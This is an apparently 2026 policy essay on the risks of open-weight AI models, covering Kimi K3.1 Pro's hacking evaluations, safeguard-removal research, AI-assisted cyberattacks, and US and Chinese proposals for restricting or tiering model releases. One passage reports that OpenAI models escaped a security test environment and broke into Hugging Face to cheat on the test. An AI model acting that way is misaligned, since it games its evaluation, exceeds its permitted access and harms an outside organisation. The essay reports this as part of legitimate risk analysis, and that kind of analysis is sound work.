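Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training after the initial stage, mainly in programming and long tasks. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as this training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public version, the company removed the security data from both and kept the general programming tasks.

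Moonshot then measured the effect on a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the public version solved 81.0%. The original K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

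The extra training would therefore have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers provide, but the comparison shows that this kind of filtering achieved little. Much of the skill needed to exploit a program is general programming skill, so removing the security training leaves most of the ability in place.

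AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a weak safety standard because those closed models came with filters and account checks, so a model well behind the best closed one can still be the most capable one that a criminal can use without restrictions.

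Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, so the company was at most a day late.

A month later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in June.

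*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's tests. The first network had up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. Starting from inside, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the second network, the models started from outside without a password. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 never finished. A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. Neither model got all the way through the third network, which had no known weakness, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did in every completed run. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to modify or trick it.

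The tests included too few attempts to rule out a moderate difference between the two models. The networks again had no active defenders, and AISI did not test exploit writing, where K3 had been furthest behind. The delay between the two models still fits the July estimate. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, K3.1 Pro became available about four and a half months later, and its weights followed within another two weeks. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 gave defenders roughly five months before anyone could download a model that performed similarly in these tests. AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

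### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights that later training cannot easily remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attempts to remove their safeguards. The safeguards withstood many of the attacks the researchers tried. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that modest changes to an attack could defeat such methods. They warned that durability tests can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is. A developer can test only the attacks it thinks of, and it cannot repair a weakness that someone else finds after the weights are published.

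Filtering the data from the start of training has given better results, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training a series of models from scratch. The models performed as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added later. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

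For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot applied its filter to a model that could already do some hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Much of the danger in biology also lies in specialised facts, which a developer can leave out without making the model worse at most other things. Hacking depends more on general skill with software, so filtering it out could make a model less useful to programmers, who are among the main customers. The method also needs testing at a larger scale, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth as many as K3.

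Another approach is to test what a model could do without its safeguards, on the assumption that somebody will remove them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what other open-weight models could do in biology. Such a test does not make the model safer, but it gives the developer a much better basis for deciding whether to publish than a test with the model's refusals intact.

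Companies also offer separate filters that people can install alongside an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions Shieldstral, a small model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school or business could use it to stop its own users from getting harmful answers, but an attacker running their own copy of the open-weight model would not install it.

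Some developers include little protection to begin with. The same article reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Refusals would still hinder some people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, so leaving refusals out makes misuse easier than it needs to be.

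### How much risk one release adds

None of these results alone establishes how much harm K3 will cause, because attackers already had other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to make the comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who assesses the marginal risk of an open model to take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
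2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and older technology such as search engines.
5. Consider how easily society can defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used the framework to review earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a model could explain how to do something dangerous, but not check whether a search engine could too. They judged that open models posed a low marginal risk at the time in the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

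One realistic threat is that a criminal of modest skill uses K3 to break into small organisations. Before K3's release, such a person already had ordinary hacking tools, stolen or resold access to closed models, and GLM-5.2. Existing defences include software updates, antivirus programs and stronger login methods, but many small organisations use them badly or not at all.

The evidence for the fourth step depends on what K3 is compared with. K3 has no abilities beyond those of the best closed models, which did much better in the government tests. But it got six steps further through the simulated network on average than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight alternative, and completed one attack. Someone who could not get past a closed model's filters therefore gained a moderately better tool in July.

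K3.1 Pro is a harder case. Constantin reports that it scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of exploiting flaws, compared with 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. By that measure, the release added little for anyone who could already use DeepSeek's model. But AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 in complete attacks on a network. The two results are compatible because exploiting one flaw and managing a long attack are different abilities, and AISI's result is evidence that the release added real risk. AISI is also a government institute, whereas Moonshot designed and ran its test itself.

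The fifth step gives some reassurance, since neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got through the network that had no known weaknesses. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. But Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the defensive benefit is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is a well-staffed technology company, so its experience is not a good guide to what a hospital could do with the same model.

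The main uncertainty is how many attackers will use the model and how often they will succeed against real defenders. The tests measure Δp, the added chance of success, but provide almost no information about N, the number of people with access, or q, the share of them who intend harm. The framework helps expose such gaps, and under it the ability to do something harmful is not enough to make a model dangerous. To catch risk that accumulates over several releases, an assessor should also compare each new model with what was available a year earlier. The score on Moonshot's test rose from 33.3% to 81.0% in about three months.

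### Attacks in autumn 2026

Evidence of actual misuse grew stronger towards the end of the year. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to the NCSC, attackers were using software designed for authorised security tests, which directs AI agents through the steps of an attack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission. The NCSC said this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

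Earlier that month, the NCSC had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports may measure different things, because an attacker can use AI to exploit an old flaw rather than a newly discovered one.

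Japan has published clearer figures. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the number of reports doesn't show how many.

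These reports do not show how much of the increase is due to open weights. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together, without giving a share for either. Resold access is a failure of hosted access, because it lets people use a closed model without passing the provider's checks themselves. The attack software is a third cause, and it could work with open or closed models. K3.1 Pro's weights cannot have started the rise, because it began in September and Moonshot published them in November. K3's weights were available in time, but the NCSC does not name K3.

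Attribution would be difficult to improve because a victim usually sees the intruder's actions but not the model that planned them. Companies such as Anthropic can detect and report abuse of their own hosted models, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid that monitoring. Published cases will therefore tend to overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models.

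The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This is evidence against a large increase in what each attacker can do, but the added harm could still be large if the tools make attacks cheaper. If an attack costs a tenth as much, a gang can target ten times as many organisations on the same budget, and small firms that were once not worth the effort may become targets.

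### Spread without a decision to publish

Capabilities also spread when developers try to keep them to themselves. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 because every approved researcher had a full copy, so any one of them could make it public. Later that year, Meta chose to publish the model's successor, Llama 2.

LLaMA also showed how cheaply people could pass abilities from a closed model to one they could download. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used a technique called distillation, training the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. This cost less than $600, and in a small comparison the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. The researchers soon took down their public demonstration, partly over safety concerns, but they had published the examples and the training code, so anybody with the leaked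 weights could repeat the work.

After K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, made a similar accusation, alleging that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well in general but poorly at hacking. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its answers would have contained few examples of advanced hacking. If so, filters on a hosted model can slow the spread of a dangerous ability to other developers' models as well as stop individual users.

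The explanation is plausible but unproven. Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them. K3.1 Pro became far better at hacking a few months later, which Moonshot attributes to its own additional training. If Moonshot is right, blocking distillation can delay a capable developer but will not stop it.

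Developers can replicate a model without a leak or a stronger model's answers to train on. Two graduates rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and academic and commercial teams produced alternatives to AlphaFold 3 within months. Recreating one of today's best general models takes far more money and chips, so fewer groups can do it. But each group decides for itself whether to publish, and if even one does, everyone else can use its model.

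Falling prices spread these capabilities further. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of answering at 75% accuracy fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures cover the use of models, and training costs may not fall at the same rate. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given level of performance would drop to about a third in the five months between the launch of Mythos 5 and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. Defenders benefit from lower prices too, but they have to check and repair every system they are responsible for, while an attacker only has to find one they missed.

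## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington for several reasons, each with a different remedy. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a powerful model nobody can recall, the developer's nationality is irrelevant and a government should test every such model before release. The government has a reason to discourage even harmless Chinese models if the concern is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The complaint that Moonshot had copied American models through distillation concerns intellectual property.

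### What Washington considered

The administration was already hesitating before K3 appeared. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

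After K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other ideas that officials floated, including emergency powers to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on government use, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and compulsory disclosure.

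On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies published an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. More than 150 companies eventually signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

Both sides had money at stake. A ban would remove cheap competitors to closed developers, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, feared "regulatory capture", meaning safety rules that entrench the largest firms. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He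 argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not affect the people he worried about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Just Security suspects that action against distillation would remove Anthropic's main open competitors anyway.

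By late November the executive branch had not restricted Chinese open-weight models or punished their developers over K3. Several narrower proposals were still alive.

| Proposal | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office | Under discussion in November |
| A ban on federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, in the China FIREWALL Act of 1 October | A bill |
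| A ban on Defense Department use, including models derived from Chinese ones | The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, section 1651 | Not yet law in mid-October |
| A ban in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, plus an American open-weight programme | The chairmen of two House committees, on 20 November | Recommendations |

The details of the two bills come from *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering what to put in the defence bill.

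The disclosure plan is meant to shame companies out of using Chinese models without provoking industry or Beijing. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the example of Airbnb, which would have to disclose its use of Chinese models on its website. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, though it says that most of its AI work runs on American models. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

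The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China (2026) compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees make 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

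Some of the remedies would increase the supply of open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Promoting American models would reduce dependence on China, but it would reduce misuse only if attackers switched from more capable Chinese models to safer American ones, which they have no reason to do.

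### China's draft export controls

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why China's government has promoted open weights. Publishing models lets developers around the world improve them, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the leading Chinese models and spreads Chinese technical standards abroad.

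But Chinese officials and scholars also worry about releases that nobody can undo. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security. By July, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

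On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

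A new release of a restricted model would therefore seem to need permission, but on easier terms than other exports. The draft has not stopped powerful releases so far, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks later. But it gives Beijing a way to stop one, which the United States lacks.

### Concentrated power

If only a few companies are allowed to hold the most capable models, those companies and the governments that control them gain power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme case. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their work would remove that check. The risk is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or if a small group has exclusive access to the most powerful ones. Publishing a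 model's weights ends exclusive access to that model.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, reported that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices themselves, and under either arrangement a handful of people decided who could use the strongest systems.

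However, publishing a model helps against a would-be dictator only if it is about as powerful as the dictator's. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, and developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else sees them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran partly on an unreleased model. The same weights are also more useful to whoever has more computers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. An opposition party would have far less. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) likewise denies that open weights are a panacea for democratisation.

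Davidson and colleagues favour giving several independent parties access to powerful systems. Legislatures, courts, auditors and rival companies could then check one another without every criminal getting the same tools. But in 2026 the companies and the White House chose who had access, and they did not have to include anyone who might oppose them.

The worry about concentrated power extends to more dangerous models than any other argument for openness, because the models that confer the most power are also likely to be the most dangerous. It supports release even above a danger threshold, unless enough independent institutions have access. But if a model could help a small group kill millions of people, sharing access among such institutions is still better than publishing it, since publication would create one danger to reduce another. For less dangerous models, concentrated power is a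 good reason to publish.

### Activists under authoritarian governments

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who needs to plan a protest before morning. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand the records, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because closed models usually require a card from a bank that the company trusts. A model on her own laptop avoids these problems, and nobody can close her account. Alex Gladstein, of the Human Rights Foundation, has helped train dozens of activists, who have used AI agents to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

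The privacy argument is sound, but it applies only to models that a person can run at home. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. A model the size of K3 needs rented servers, so the dissident would again have to trust a company, though she could still choose one in a safer country.

The police can download the same model and run many more copies. Also, most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and developers who serve the public in China must satisfy its strict content rules. Skilled users can retrain a model to remove any resulting bias, but they have to notice it first.

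The freedom argument supports open release only below a danger threshold, because planning a protest, editing a video or building a small app does not require a model that can hack into a bank. But general programming skill and hacking skill improve together, as Moonshot discovered when it tried to remove the hacking ability from K3.1 Pro, so a strict threshold could eventually exclude the assistants that Gladstein wants activists to have.

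### Owning a model

The American export controls of June 2026 gave other countries a practical reason to want their own models. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access to Claude Fable because of an order from a government they could not vote for. Lawfare reports that the loss of trust outlasted the order. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged foreign customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate".

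Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars object to foreign closed models because they take data out of the country, prevent inspection and can be cut off suddenly. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but the company that provides it can still withdraw it. By this reasoning, only someone who holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data and be sure that it will remain available.

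But the owner of a copy still depends on others for the technology around it. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies are repeating Huawei's strategy of giving away one part, in this case the model, and selling the rest. According to the House report, some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A legal scholar quoted by Cheung and Wang openly welcomes this influence, writing that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the accompanying standards.

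A country that downloads a model keeps that version for good but has no right to the next one. After a year, its model may be reliable but well behind the models its neighbours rent. This matters little to a tax office or a hospital, because a model that summarises records accurately will still do so. These users don't need a model with capabilities above a danger threshold. Only a state that wants the strongest available model for its army or intelligence service does, and giving it one would be power-sharing.

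### Defenders who need the same tools

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, which meant submitting the real commands and code from the attack. The closed models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish these requests from an attack.

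The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on their own hardware. According to the company's account, which Uren quotes, AI agents worked through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline and found which passwords and keys the intruders had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

The case shows that a filter can block a defender's work during an attack, but it is weaker evidence that everyone needs the model. A vetted account with looser filters would also have let Hugging Face submit the attack data, if it had been arranged beforehand. Even a two-day approval is too slow during a break-in. Using such an account would still have meant sending the data to another company, so organisations with strict secrecy rules could instead receive a copy of the weights under a security agreement.

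Attackers also use open tools. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. This is more specific than most evidence of misuse, but DeepSeek also offers hosted access, so the attacker may not have needed the published weights.

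The industry letter admits that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argues that broad access helps defenders to find and repair flaws. Amodei doubts that this holds in every field. He writes that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

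In computer security, the argument that open release helps defenders still applies to models above a danger threshold, because defenders need tools that match the attackers' tools. But defenders can get these through vetted access instead, if it is fast and includes small organisations. The argument is much weaker in biology, where defence depends on physical measures such as vaccination, which a model cannot carry out.

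### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who also worked on the 2024 framework for marginal risk, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform. In practice, resilience means measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as faster software repairs, tested backups, better disease surveillance and banks that can recognise a forged voice.

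The case against relying on non-proliferation is that it eventually fails. If open models catch up within months, a country that has not used the delay to strengthen its defences will be just as vulnerable to the same attack. Resilience also protects against leaked closed models, accounts resold by criminals, and models that states build in secret. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly warns that restrictions will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors and that institutions must adapt to widely available tools.

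Yet resilience takes time to build, and restricting models is one way to gain that time. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If hospitals are slow to adopt useful AI, they will probably be slow to defend themselves against harmful AI too. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That was enough time for a browser maker to repair many flaws, but probably not for a small hospital to replace its old computers.

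How far resilience can replace restriction depends on the threat. K3.1 Pro could not get through a simulated network that had no known weaknesses, which suggests that good defences still work against that level of skill. There is no comparable evidence that defences would work against an engineered pandemic. The resilience argument therefore supports publishing models whose misuse society can already withstand, and the threshold for restricting models should rise as defences improve.

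### What a ban could cover and what it would miss

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer differs for government purchases, business use, hosting and private copies.

A government can most easily control its own purchases, but to do so it has to know which models a product uses. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and rename it. Developers have published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, and Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Anysphere, began as a version of Kimi. The Senate's draft therefore covers models whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from a banned model. Enforcing that would require what the House committees call an AI bill of materials, a list of the models that went into a product.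 Suppliers could provide this list, but inspectors would find it hard to detect a false one.

A ban on business use would also restrict companies that obey the law. This could reduce dependence on China but would hardly affect misuse. It would also hurt people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects a ban to weaken American competition and advises governments to "regulate conduct, not code".

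Supporters of a ban have a good reply to the claim that only criminals would keep the models. Tech Policy Press compares the claim to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, but points out that gun bans have improved public safety in many countries. Attackers need a source for the weights and computers to run them on. American law can reach Hugging Face (which Nvidia has acquired, according to Gladstein) and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

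This argument is most persuasive for very large models. K3 cannot run on a laptop, so a ban on hosting it would make it harder for many low-skilled criminals to use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The United States does not control all of them. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's own chips could run K3 almost as soon as Moonshot published it. A ban would also miss existing private copies, foreign download sites and models small enough for an ordinary office server. Its effect would shrink as running a capable model becomes cheaper.

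American law is another obstacle. Cheung and Wang write that the American government has no legal means of controlling published weights. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what American firms can sell to it but would not make K3 illegal. Hugging Face's staff used Zhipu's model in July even though Zhipu is already on the list. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, and recommends that any licensing system protect free speech.

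Companies can also make distillation harder without a ban. In October Anthropic limited what users can extract from its models' reasoning and introduced a system that detects bulk copying. According to company figures cited by CTB with Zhou Zhou, the measures cut the reasoning text that copiers could extract by 90 to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for government action. These defences may slow developers who rely on copying, but the researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball of OpenAI doubt that distillation accounts for K3's performance.

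All these bans would restrict models by country of origin, although a model's danger does not depend on where its developer is based. They would prohibit a harmless Chinese translation model and still allow dangerous American models. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, the government has to examine what each model can do.

### Release in tiers decided by tests

Just Security proposes that governments allow any model, Chinese or American, onto the market once it has passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that an industry body run such tests, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, supervise a network of approved auditors. China already requires developers to submit models for review before using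 them to serve the public there, although that review concerns political content.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues that a developer should open a model in proportion to how safe the developer has shown it to be, because a single pass mark allows only two outcomes. Most models could remain free to download. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they cannot copy its weights.

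The evidence would take the form of a safety case, a method that AISI, its British counterpart, also uses. The developer makes a precise claim, such as "this model does not help a novice make a pathogen", and supports it with test results and an argument that connects the two. Özcan and colleagues do not number the tiers or fix the tests. One way to fill in the scheme would be:

| Tier | Who can do what | Evidence needed first |
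|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can copy and alter the weights | Even after experts remove the refusals and retrain the model for harm, it adds little to what attackers can already do |
| Verified download | Approved researchers hold copies | A benefit that hosted access cannot provide, and proof that each recipient can prevent theft |
| Sandbox or hosted access | People use the model but never hold the weights | Filters and monitoring that withstand determined attacks, and strong protection of the weights |
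| No outside access | Only the developer and official testers use the model | None; this is the default when tests show a severe danger or cannot rule one out |

Open download needs the most demanding evidence because a mistake is permanent. Just Security suggests that a regulator could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. This works for a hosted model, but withdrawing published weights would only end lawful hosting. Tests before release therefore have to allow a margin for better tools and further training afterwards. Verified download also needs care, as the LLaMA leak showed.

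Evidence about biological risk is the hardest to obtain. A trial with novices in a real laboratory takes months and can still be inconclusive, as the 2025 trial was. A new model may be obsolete before such a trial ends. Regulators would therefore have to rely mainly on quicker computer-based tests, and decide in advance which scores would block a release until better evidence arrived. Supporters of openness can reasonably object that these tests may exaggerate the danger. An independent appeal and a fixed deadline for decisions would limit the harm from a false alarm.

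Özcan and colleagues think that, under a consistent policy, some models may one day be too dangerous to release at any tier of openness, leaving most of the world without access to them. That would bring back the problem of concentrated power in its most severe form. A tiered system therefore needs rules on who can join the approved groups, with places for foreign researchers, small organisations and critics of the government that runs the tests.

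It also needs more than one government. An American regulator can keep a model off American servers but cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing one. Chen's three levels resemble the Western proposals, and the October draft could give the commerce ministry authority to apply something like them. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons, because it would suffer from them as well. Just Security goes further and suggests that China help set up a neutral international agency whose test results all governments would accept.

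## The New Delhi charter: sharing computing power and skills

The United States and China both endorsed a declaration on sharing AI in February 2026, five months before they fell out over Kimi K3. The declaration came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture.

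The declaration's endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that every country can develop and use AI. They also "take note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". The charter is meant to promote access to basic AI resources (such as compute, datasets and open-source models), support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems.

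In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing its contents. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself. Neither text commits governments to supplying chips. The declaration specifies no amount of compute, no budget and no deadline. It also omits the word "safety", which appeared 15 times in the 2023 declaration, although its endorsers recognise the importance of security.

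Little international sharing of compute has followed so far. Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, made separate commitments at the summit, but only to publish anonymised data on AI use and to test models better in neglected languages. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July, was another possible route to sharing compute. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue produce an "AI Infrastructure Access Framework" for fair access to compute, data and skills. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so even full agreement there would not have obliged anyone to provide chips. By the end of July, campaigners at Citizens' Track on AI were publishing recommendations for the next meeting.

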